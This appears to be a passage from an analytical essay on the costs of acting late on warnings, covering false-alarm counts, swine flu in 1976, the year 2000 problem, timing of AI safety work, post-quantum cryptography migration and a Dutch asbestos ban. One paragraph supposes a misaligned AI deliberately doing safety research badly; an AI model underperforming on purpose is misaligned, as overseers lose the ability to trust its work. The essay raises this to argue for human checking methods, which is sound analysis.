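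Cox (2007) criticized their criteria in *Regulatory False Positives*, responding to an earlier version of the count by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He argues that they classified many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values or a statistical association as proof of cause. He also objects to calling a risk real because a company had contaminated its own product. The list does count benzene in Perrier water as a real risk, along with monosodium glutamate. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

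The 32 undecided cases are a larger problem. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If only the settled cases count, there were 28 real risks and four false alarms, so one warning in eight was false. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on all of them, there would be 36 false alarms against 28 real risks.

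Sorting the 88 cases perfectly would still not show how often warnings are wrong, because the researchers collected complaints about overreaction, not warnings in general. Their definition also leaves out mistaken warnings that regulators resisted, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim led some British parents to stop vaccinating their children, though no regulator told them to.

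### Swine flu, 1976

Hansen and Tickner's best-documented false alarm shows why a warning can be wrong and still justify action. In January 1976 soldiers fell ill with influenza at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base with about 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). One soldier died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Blood tests showed that it had infected about 200 soldiers, though most cases were mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the then director of the US infectious disease institute.

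Experts had several reasons for alarm. New strains typically appeared at low levels late in one season and returned as epidemics in the next. According to two theories of influenza cycles, one of eleven years and one of sixty or seventy, an epidemic was due at about that time. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

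The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and the 1957 pandemic $7 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented half of such a loss, then on what people knew in March, the programme was worth its planned cost if the chance of a pandemic was above 7 percent, using the 1968 loss, or 4 percent, using the 1957 loss. Adjusting the losses for inflation would lower both thresholds, and so would any serious chance of a repeat of 1918. A scientist who believed that every new strain so far had caused an epidemic could reasonably have put the chance well above 7 percent.

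Nobody based the decision on this calculation. A history of the affair published by the National Academies describes scientists who disliked putting numbers on their judgments. Some did estimate the probability of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. Without a figure, it was hard to notice when the case for vaccination had weakened. British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild, and no cases appeared outside Fort Dix. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

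Vaccination went ahead, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. After ten weeks the authorities suspended the programme because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, appeared to be about seven times as common among the vaccinated, a figure given in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, though some of those people would have fallen ill anyway.

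The vaccination effort cost the federal government more than $100 million and state and local agencies about $24 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits added roughly another $100 million. Using the full cost instead of the planned cost raises the break-even chances to about 11 and 6 percent. The public also lost confidence in vaccination decisions, which is harder to express in dollars. But the country gained a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

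Participants have defended the decision. One of Ford's advisers writes in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that his demand for immediate vaccination rested on the science available in an unprecedented situation. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* adds that if the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed its small apparent risk. This defence is convincing for the decision to buy vaccine in March, but weaker for the decision to start injecting people in the autumn, when p had fallen and C was about to include side effects.

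### The year 2000 problem

It was clear afterwards that swine flu had not returned, but the outcome of the year 2000 problem did not show whether the warning had been right. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the fault, at a worldwide cost usually estimated at several hundred billion dollars. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, as would be expected whether the repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary.

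The fault was real. A system that processed data from American spy satellites failed at the turn of the year, and a laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The dispute is about B, the damage that the spending prevented.

The best evidence comes from countries and firms that did little. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had few serious failures. Many small firms in the high-spending countries did almost nothing and also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin has used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was wasted, and that most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

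Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters relied less on computers and benefited from work done elsewhere, because software companies sent the same fixes to all their customers. This argument is convincing for Russia's banks and power stations, but less so for small American firms, which operated in a heavily computerised economy and still suffered no great harm. Most likely, the repairs to banking, telephone and power systems were very valuable, but checking every office computer was not.

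None of this evidence was available in 1997, when managers had to decide whether to pay for repairs. The results from Italy can improve an estimate of what the repairs achieved, but they cannot show whether it was reasonable to pay for them at the time.

### A warning with a 5 percent chance of being right

In a hypothetical case, a danger would do $10 billion of damage. Preparing for it costs $80 million and would prevent 40 percent of the damage, so B, the damage prevented, is $4 billion. Most experts think the warning is mistaken and put its chance of being right at 5 percent. The expected saving is 0.05 × $4 billion, or $200 million, which is more than the $80 million cost. Preparation is justified, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

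The break-even probability is C divided by B, here 2 percent. If the experts' 5 percent should have been 1 percent, the expected saving is only $40 million, which is less than the preparation would cost. Debating whether the warning is "credible" would obscure this difference, because people could reasonably use the word for either figure.

Talbot Page applied the same reasoning to environmental policy in a 1978 analysis, described in a National Academies volume, that weighed the consequences and probability of each kind of error. He argued that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit at risk, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety can be enough to justify action. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch et al., 2009) describes a similar choice early in an epidemic, when officials must weigh the small but nearly certain harm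 of intervening against a larger harm that may never occur.

A government that followed this rule would raise many false alarms. If it prepared for twenty separate dangers like the invented one, it would spend $1.6 billion and expect one to be real, saving $4 billion. Preparing for the other nineteen would look like a blunder. A low count of false alarms, such as Hansen and Tickner's, may therefore mean that regulators wait until a danger is almost proven. Hansen and Tickner suspect that regulators have worked harder to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real dangers.

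### Ten warnings and one budget

Suppose ten such warnings arrive together, each about a different danger but with the same costs and 5 percent chance. If the government can raise the money, all ten still pass the test, and it should spend $800 million for an expected saving of $2 billion.

If the government has only $160 million, it can act on two of the ten warnings. The cost of preparing for one danger now includes the protection that the same money would have bought against another, so passing the test is no longer enough to justify action. The government has to rank its options by expected savings per dollar. Preparing for any of these dangers has an expected saving of $2.50 per dollar, so a project expected to save $3 per dollar should be funded ahead of any of them. According to another National Academies passage, cautious risk rules assume that opportunity costs are insignificant.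 That assumption fails here because the government can't afford to act on every warning.

Competition also favours preparations that work against several dangers at once. A monitoring system that costs $80 million and prevents only 10 percent of the damage from each of the ten dangers would save an expected 10 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $500 million. That is two and a half times the expected saving from a specialised programme at the same price.

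If the government buys two specialised programmes instead, it leaves eight warnings unanswered. If each of those eight dangers independently has a 5 percent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. So even if there was no better use for the money, there is about a one-in-three chance that a historian will later find a credible warning that passed the test on its own and proved right, but that officials did not act on. To show that the officials made a mistake, the historian would also have to show that they spent the money on something worse.

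## Which preparations could have used the lost time

A lost year does little harm if people can do the same work just as well afterwards. If a country needs 60 person-years of safety inspections before a technology arrives in ten years, six inspectors could spread the work over the whole period, or twelve could do it in the last five years. A five-year delay would mainly mean hiring six more inspectors. But if the country needs ten year-long studies, each of which depends on the results of the one before, a five-year delay would leave five of them undone when the technology arrives, however many scientists the country employs.

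Studies like these are serial work, meaning that their steps must follow one another, so more people or money cannot shorten them much. For example, asbestosis usually takes ten years or more to appear, so doctors would have had to wait until the 1940s to learn whether Britain's 1931 dust regulations prevented it, even if they had examined thousands of new workers instead of hundreds.

A list of everything people could have done in the lost years overstates the loss unless the analyst also asks how much worse each item would be if done later. When people can catch up on the work, r(T − d), the risk after a late start, stays close to r(T), the risk after a start on time.

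### When an hour of work is worth most

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord set out the reasons for working early and for working late on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He expected the effort against them to last for decades.

The reason for working late is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to deal with it. In his example, someone spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She then learns that policy work would have been more useful, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that AI was not the greatest danger. If she had waited, she would have known better where to direct her effort.

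Some work is worth more the earlier people do it, and Ord's first example is course setting, which corrects the direction of an effort. A movement may be training specialists in one danger when it needs generalists, and each year that nobody notices adds more people with the wrong training. Counting the deaths of asbestos workers in 1898 would also have been course setting, because it would have shown whether asbestos deserved more attention than the three other dusty trades in the same report.

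Self-improvement also brings benefits for longer if it comes early. A student who takes a degree at the start of a career has more years to use it, and an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 gains every year afterwards. An early start also gives money and movements more time to grow. Money invested at a few percent above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could yield a hundred hours of work later. But recruitment slows once the most willing people have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

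Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth, the number of stages that must follow one another. Skyscraper builders, for example, must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. He is less sure of this reason than of the others, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, losing a year two decades before the technology arrives does almost no harm by reducing the time for these stages.

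He concluded that people should first build resources that would help against almost any danger, such as money, political influence and committed supporters, and leave most direct research until later. He guessed that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

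This advice depends on how much time is left. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years to prepare. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, as it would have in *AI 2040* if the two governments had not postponed it, only 16 years were left when he wrote, and recruits and investments have about half as long to produce results.

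### Preparing for an early arrival

Nobody knows when a transformative technology will arrive, which is a reason to do some direct research early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares the problem of making AI safe if human-level AI arrives within 20 years with the problem of making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Almost everyone at the time thought the later arrival much more likely, which on its own seems to favor putting the effort into the second problem.

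His argument against this starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose the solution could equally well take tens, hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of researcher-years. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds the same chance of success, so adding one researcher-year to a total of 100 does as much good as adding ten to a total of 1,000. The value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/R, where R is all the work the problem will receive before arrival. This gives his main formula:

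v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [R(later) / R(soon)]

where

- v is the expected value of an extra unit of work done now;
- p is the probability that people will face the problem;
- n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, given nearsightedness;
- R is the total relevant work the problem will receive before arrival.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra year of work aimed at an early arrival was worth about three times as much as one aimed at a late arrival, although the researchers thought the early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

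The last ratio produces this result. One more researcher today will hardly matter if AI arrives in 50 years, because a larger and richer field will have decades to work on it, but if AI arrives in ten years, only people working now can help.

Present work may also attract more work later, which the formula ignores. Cotton-Barratt's second model takes the opposite extreme and assumes that raising the total effort by 1 percent today keeps it 1 percent higher until arrival. The date of arrival then no longer matters, and the formula becomes the ratio of probabilities multiplied by the ratio of past work on the two problems. With a ratio of probabilities of 0.22 and a median ratio of past work of 3, the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. He expects the truth to lie between the two models.

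The inputs are weak because only five people estimated most of the ratios, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the assumption of diminishing returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. If every researcher-year added the same chance of success however many had come before, the last ratio would no longer apply and the product would be 0.33, which favours the late arrival. R also counts effort without accounting for steps that must be done in order. If a solution takes 15 successive years of work and AI arrives in 10, extra people cannot finish it in time.

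The probabilities are easy to update. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, so anyone who now thinks arrival by then is as likely as arrival in the following fifty years would set the first ratio to 1. With the other medians unchanged, the first model then gives 15 and the second gives 3. Both results favour preparing for an early arrival.

Most of the loss from preparing late comes from scenarios in which the technology arrives early. Under the same assumption about difficulty, with equal effort each year, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the years worked. Losing one year out of ten lowers that logarithm by 0.105, while losing one out of forty lowers it by 0.025, about a quarter as much. If arrival in ten years and arrival in forty are equally likely, the expected loss is 60 percent higher than the loss calculated from their average of 25 years. An estimate based on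 a single expected arrival date will therefore usually be too low.

People may still avoid such work because it will probably make them look foolish. Cotton-Barratt points out that if early arrival has a 1 percent chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 percent chance of seeming to have wasted those years.

### The last months before arrival

*Slowing AI* suggests that time is worth most shortly before dangerous systems appear. If so, one reason is that developers can then spend the extra resources needed to make a particular system safe, which writers on AI safety call the alignment tax. They cannot do this before the system exists. Many of the advantages of working late depend on people realising that dangerous systems are close, so a field that misjudges the date will not get those advantages.

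Even if the claim is true, a late start can still do harm. It delays every step, so the last step goes undone. Builders who start a ten-storey tower late still lay the foundations, but they run out of time before the top floor. Similarly, the first year of safety research might produce little of value, but losing it might still mean losing a year of the best work at the end, because researchers would spend that final year learning what they would otherwise have already known.

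This reasoning applies only if later work builds on earlier work. If researchers discarded everything from the first year because they had misunderstood what AI systems would look like, losing that year would have done no harm. An analyst can look for evidence by checking, for example, whether today's methods developed from those in the early papers or replaced them.

The value of the last months can be a reason to prepare early. One reader of *Slowing AI* suggests researching ahead of time how to make the final period last longer. An agreement to slow down at the right moment is hard to negotiate once that moment has come.

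### Working back from a deadline

The move to new encryption is a useful example because its serial steps have known lengths. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which ordinary computers cannot break in practice but a large quantum computer could. No such machine exists yet, but spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once one is built, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

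The cryptographer Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets have to change well before the machine exists. Secrets are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years they must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists.

Suppose messages must stay secret for x = 10 years, the change takes y = 8 years, and the machine arrives in z = 12 years. An organisation that starts work at the beginning of 2027 finishes in 2035, and the machine arrives in 2039. Messages sent before 2029 are safe because they stop mattering before the machine arrives. An eavesdropper who recorded the messages sent between 2029 and 2035 can read all six years' worth while they still matter. A message sent just before the change is finished in 2035 has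 to stay secret until 2045, so it loses six years of secrecy. If the organisation starts a year late, it loses a seventh year of messages.

The harm can grow faster than this count does. If harm depends on how long each message stays readable, the total exposure is six years of messages times an average of three years each, or 18. Another year's delay raises it to seven times three and a half, or 24.5.

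Subtracting the 10-year and 8-year steps from 2039 gives a latest safe start of 2021. For any serial preparation, the arrival date minus the total length of the steps that cannot overlap is the last date on which people could have started and still finished. Delay before that date only uses up slack, but each year lost afterwards leaves some of the work unfinished. Slack also has value when the arrival date is uncertain, because the latest safe start may turn out to have been earlier than expected.

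For some secrets, that date has long passed. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives 25 to 75 years or more as the time national-security information must stay secret, and 5 to 10 years or more as the time needed to change the encryption. If the machine is 12 years away, the government can no longer protect a secret with a 25-year life that somebody recorded in the past 13 years.

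Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, usually allow more time. An attacker cannot forge one until the machine exists, so they gain nothing by recording signatures today. The exceptions are signatures that must remain trustworthy for many years. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) treats these separately, replacing x with the required life of the identity or signed document.

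Mosca's inequality also treats z as a known number. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, replaces it with a probability. In a simplified version of his formula, each further year of delay costs

the value of the new secrets sent in a year × the share an eavesdropper can record × the chance that the machine arrives while they still matter.

Shaw takes the probability from a 2025 survey of 26 experts, who put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 28 to 49 percent. If a company sends $1 million worth of new secrets each year, an eavesdropper can record half of them, and they matter for ten years, a year's delay costs between $140,000 and $245,000. Shaw's full formula gives a lower figure because it discounts future losses and accounts for ordinary hackers who might steal the data first.

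Shaw also tested which inputs matter most in four public systems, using values he assumed from their documentation. The value of the data and how quickly new data replaces it accounted for 73 to 91 percent of the uncertainty in the quantum cost, and the arrival date accounted for 3 to 17 percent. If real organisations are similar, they may learn more from listing their secrets than from debating the arrival date.

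### Official dates and a moving arrival date

Governments have used this reasoning to set timetables for moving to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and digital signatures that should resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. techUK's *UK post-quantum cryptography* compares the main timetables.

| Place | Priority systems | Wider migration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 | Binding on specified federal systems |
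| United Kingdom | 2031, with plans ready by 2028 | 2035 | Advisory |
| European Union | 2030, with national work starting by the end of 2026 | 2035 for medium-risk uses | Coordinated roadmap |
| Australia | No separate date | 2030 | Recommended |
| Japan | No separate date | 2035, government systems only | Aim in principle |

The American dates come from an order that President Trump signed on June 22, 2026. The order also calls for a pilot project by the end of 2027 and a proposed rule requiring contractors to comply by the end of 2030 (Federal Register, 2026). The goal set in 2022 was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, told FedScoop that even 2031 is "too late. Way too late", because adversaries can already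 collect the data.

*GAUGE* (2026) points out that any such deadline is an implicit bet on the arrival date. If an agency keeps using the old encryption until the end of 2035 for secrets that must last ten years, it is betting that nobody will have a machine that can break that encryption before the end of 2045. For secrets that must last 25 years, the bet runs to the end of 2060.

These bets look worse than they did a few years ago. *PMMP* (2023) described the prevailing expert assumption as 2040 to 2050. Shaw fits a curve to each end of the 2025 survey's range, and the curves reach a 50% probability after 10.2 and 14.8 years, or between about 2035 and 2040. The two sources do not measure quite the same thing, but the expected dates have clearly moved earlier.

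Estimates moved again in 2026. According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, the internet company Cloudflare warned in April that the danger was approaching faster than people had thought, and Microsoft said it expects to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, half the time it originally projected. Microsoft is forecasting its own product, so its date deserves some caution.

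Engineers also now think a smaller quantum computer than previously estimated could break RSA encryption. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* summarises a report that puts the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break a common form of RSA at 20 million in 2021. By March 2026, one estimate was under 500,000 and another, for a different type of hardware, was about 10,000. These figures are second-hand and don't show when such a machine could be built, but they give less reason to expect a long wait.

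In December 2026, the US National Security Agency told the owners of national-security systems to speed up their migration immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice, which cites discoveries by AI companies that affect some encryption now in use. The companies disclosed these discoveries to the government, but the details are not public. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a joint statement by American agencies that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its timetable and asked organisations to focus on finishing the most urgent work by January 1, 2031.

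The episode means that z has to be defined more broadly, as the time until anyone can break the encryption by any method. A mathematical discovery can arrive with less notice than a machine that takes years to build. A discovery that shortens z also has the same effect as a late start. If z falls from 12 to 8, the organisation in the example loses ten years of messages instead of six, just as it would if it had started four years late.

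### If AI can do the research later

The argument so far is based on the assumption that people do the preparatory research. If AI systems can soon do it quickly and cheaply, the years of research that people failed to do may hardly matter. In Gan's scenario, safety research ten times as productive could bring the hazard under the ceiling in less than two months, instead of at least 17 months.

Lizka, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader version of this point. People tend to imagine the most dangerous AI arriving in a world much like today's, but earlier AI systems may have changed that world first. If so, most present preparation could be nearly worthless. This is another form of Ord's nearsightedness, caused here by the effects of earlier AI. Lizka does not conclude that people should wait, because they might later wish they had worked out how to run large automated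 research projects, or laid the groundwork for a time when the public demands action on AI. The prospect of automated research therefore makes it more valuable to learn how to use such research, though it reduces the value of some other early work.

Cryptography shows what such research can do. In late November 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its unreleased Claude models had devised a new way to attack part of the mathematics behind two common post-quantum standards. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, outside cryptographers said that running the attack would take far more computing resources than is realistic, and one of them, Christopher Peikert, said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves. Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to keep to their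 timetables.

So an AI system produced original research that specialists took seriously, in a field that governments depend on for their preparations. That supports the objection, but the research did not shorten anyone's migration. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, and some experts advised combining several methods and making systems easier to update, which adds work for the organisations that are migrating.

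AI that speeds up preparation can also bring the technology's arrival closer, as the undisclosed discoveries in December suggest. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to change the encryption from eight years to six, but also helps someone break the old encryption after nine years instead of twelve. Then x + y − z rises from 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 to 10 + 6 − 9 = 7, and the organisation is a year worse off than it would be without AI.

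Whether AI can speed up research on misalignment depends partly on how well people can check the results. Cryptographers assessed Anthropic's attack within days because they could work through the mathematics and estimate how much computing it would take. By contrast, a method for giving AI systems the intended aims may work on today's models but fail on more capable ones, and nobody can test it on those until they exist. A misaligned AI may also do the research badly on purpose. Early human research on how to check such results is therefore one preparation that automation would make more valuable.

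The median forecasts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also leave only 9 to 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses the top human experts. Automated research would do most of its good in that period, and people would have to apply the results in the same period.

### What faster research cannot shorten

The history of post-quantum cryptography offers a rough estimate of how much time faster research could save. The American standards agency, NIST, began looking for new methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Federal agencies are due to finish migrating in 2035. Research and selection therefore took eight years, and deployment is due to take another eleven. If AI had made research and selection ten times as fast, the whole process would take 11.8 years instead of 19. Even instant research would have saved only eight years,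 so faster research could have made up for a government starting five years late, but not ten.

Some of those eight years went to building confidence in the candidates by letting people attack them and seeing which ones survived. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in 62 minutes. AI may help by attacking candidates far faster than people can, though officials would still have to decide when enough attacks had failed.

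The eleven years are harder to shorten because many separate organisations have to act. Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* explains that to switch encryption methods, a company needs its software, certificates, embedded devices and outside services to support the new method and still work together. Much of this depends on suppliers. Industrial equipment often stays in use for ten or twenty years or more. The National Security Agency advises owners to isolate and monitor systems that they cannot fix immediately.

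AI can speed up some of the work of replacing vulnerable encryption. Shaw has worked on a tool that uses a language model to find such encryption in program code, and this kind of search could shorten the planning stage, which Britain expects to last until 2028. But replacing an old component in a power station takes much longer than finding it.

Laws and regulations also take time, although governments can move faster when they are worried. The American order brought federal deadlines forward by four or five years, but it gave officials 180 days just to propose the rule for contractors. That is at least a third of the 9 to 18 months in the AI forecasts.

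Reaching agreement can be the slowest step in preparing, even when a technical solution already exists. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) models the switch to quantum-resistant signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum, two digital currencies whose users have to agree on major changes. If the switch starts in 2026, it finishes between about 2029 and 2031, years before a quantum computer that can break the current signatures, if one arrives in 2035. The only failure in the model combined an early quantum computer with a start delayed until about 2033. The likely cause of such a delay is that users fail to agree.

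An analyst who expects AI to do most of the research should discount lost research years, but count lost years of negotiating, legislating and replacing equipment at nearly full value. In 1944 Bush and Conant took only a few months to develop a proposal for international control of the atomic bomb. Writing it faster would not have helped, because the president had not heard it and the Soviet government was not willing to accept it.

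## Estimating losses by rerunning history with an earlier start

After the harm is done, people can count how much followed the late start, but they have to estimate how much would have followed an earlier one. Researchers do this by rerunning history in a model. They check that the model reproduces what happened, change the date when people acted, and run it again.

1. Choose a measure and an earlier date on which people could have taken it, ideally its justified-action date.
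2. Model how the harm depends on the date, using data on what happened.
3. Decide what would have moved along with the date, and hold everything else fixed.
4. Run both histories to the same end date and subtract one result from the other.
5. Repeat with other plausible assumptions and report the range.

Studies of COVID-19 have handled step 3 in different ways. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* changes when the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, starts to fall. The reproduction number began a lasting fall in the United States after 13 March 2020 and in the United Kingdom after 20 March. The study starts each fall five days earlier and keeps the daily rate of decline the same. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* models Santa Clara County in California.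 Its model follows the real epidemic until 17 March, when the county told residents to stay at home, and then runs two versions, one with the order on time and one with it a week late.

The subtraction in step 4 should use two runs of the same model, not one run and the official count. Suppose 50,000 people died, an earlier start would have reduced this to 30,000, and the model overstates deaths by 10 percent in both cases. Its two runs give 55,000 and 33,000, a difference of 22,000, close to the true 20,000. Subtracting 33,000 from the official count of 50,000 gives only 17,000.

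An estimate also depends on which history the analyst compares with the real one. CFCs warm the climate as well as destroying ozone, and Andersen and Clubb report that, compared with a world without the Montreal Protocol, the cuts made under it offset 7 to 12 years of growth in carbon dioxide emissions. The gain rises to between 30 and 45 years if the comparison is with a world where nobody acted on Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning, because every reduction since then counts.

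### Steady harm and compounding harm

The damage from a week or a year of delay depends on how the harm grows. Asbestos disease grows roughly in proportion to exposure. If factories and builders use the same amount of asbestos every year, each year of delay adds about the same number of victims, so a ten-year delay does about ten times the harm of a one-year delay.

Infections compound, because each new case produces more. If cases double every three days, a delay of t days multiplies them by

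2^(t/3)

so seven days multiply them by 5 and fourteen days by 25. Of everyone infected by the end of a week's delay, about 80 percent caught the disease during that week.

Compounding makes the estimate very sensitive to the growth rate. A two-week delay multiplies cases by about 25 if they double every three days, but by about 11 if they double every four. If harm instead accrues at a constant rate, an error of a third in the yearly damage changes the estimate by a third, however long the delay.

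### A Dutch asbestos ban in 1965

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. In a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, described by Gee and Greenberg, Heerings estimated what the country would have saved by banning it in 1965, soon after most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030. Heerings concluded that the earlier ban would have spared some 34,000 of the victims and avoided 41 billion guilders of spending on buildings and compensation. Spread evenly over the 28 years, that is about 1,200 victims and 1.5 billion guilders for each year of delay.

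Gee and Greenberg report this result without showing the calculation, but the time the diseases take to appear allows a rough check. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years, so most of the deaths between 1969 and 2030 come from exposure between 1929 and 1990. If exposure had been constant, a ban in 1965 would have removed the last 25 of those 61 years, or 41 percent. Lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years, and a similar calculation gives about 60 percent. European imports peaked in the mid-1970s, so the later years had above-average exposure, which raises both figures. Heerings' 65 percent is therefore plausible, though probably towards the high end.

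The total of 52,600 is less certain. Someone who first worked with asbestos in 1965 would typically develop mesothelioma around 2005, so most of the mesothelioma deaths that the ban would have prevented had not yet happened when Heerings made the estimate. *Asbest doodt. Nog steeds* (Ruers 2025) puts the Dutch toll at more than 16,000 dead, with about 10,000 more people carrying the disease "as a time bomb". Together that is about half the number the government expected. If the earlier ban would still have spared 65 percent, it would have saved about 17,000 people. The two totals may not count the same thing, since some victims fall ill without dying and doctors struggle to distinguish lung cancers caused by asbestos from those caused by smoking. But Ruers has campaigned for asbestos victims since the late 1980s and has little reason to choose a low figure.

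The estimate also depends on what people would have used instead. Gee and Greenberg write that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and for some uses much earlier, so a ban in 1965 would have come before some of them were ready. The ban might have sped up their development, because asbestos was cheap and its producers had formed cartels that held substitutes back. Or the government might have exempted some uses, probably including brakes, and workers in those trades would have kept breathing the dust. Disselen (1986) studied the obstacles to replacing asbestos at the request of a Dutch trade union federation, and found that people still disagreed about whether the alternatives were dangerous too.

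Some substitutes for asbestos could also have been harmful. Gee and Greenberg warn that any fibre as thin, long and durable as asbestos is likely to cause cancer, although mineral wool and glass fibre appear much less hazardous. If a rushed ban had led builders to choose a harmful substitute, we would have to subtract its victims from the estimated 34,000 people spared by an earlier ban.

The estimate should also account for the people asbestos saved. A writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires around the world in the 1870s and 1880s. Even if that was right, it would have saved about 2,100 lives in two decades, far fewer than the 34,000 victims in one small country. Asbestos brake linings also saved lives, though Gee and Greenberg point out that the linings allowed people to drive faster.

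Finally, rerunning history with a ban in 1965 assumes the ban would have passed, which sets u in the loss formula to 1. A report by the Dutch Socialist Party (SP) blames powerful asbestos-cement companies for delaying the ban by decades, and those companies would have fought it in 1965 too. If a ban that year had a one-in-four chance of passing, the expected loss falls from 34,000 victims to 8,500.

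### Leaded petrol and nitrate

When each unit of pollution does the same harm, analysts can take a shortcut and multiply the damage per unit by the number of units people released during the delay.

For leaded petrol, economists estimate how much lead in the air entered children's bodies, how much intelligence the children lost as a result, and how much income that lost them. The hardest part was measuring long-term exposure, since a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure. The American researcher Herbert Needleman solved this by testing baby teeth, where lead accumulates. To estimate the lost income, economists used evidence that losing one IQ point reduces lifetime income by 2 to 3 percent.

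Andersen and Clubb estimate that each gram of lead emitted in towns does 1.50 euros of damage, using a discount rate of 1.4 percent a year. Petrol contained about a gram per litre until the 1970s, so each litre did about 1.50 euros of damage. They put the total at 4 to 6 percent of national income a year in European Union countries. This total appears to assume that drivers burned all petrol in towns, which would make it too high. But it counts only the harm to children's intelligence and leaves out heart disease in adults.

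The European Community limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1981. By the same arithmetic, each litre sold after that did about 60 cents of damage, so if petrol sales stayed the same, a further year of delay cost 60 percent less than before. Multiplying the earlier yearly cost by all the years up to the ban in 2000 would greatly overstate the loss.

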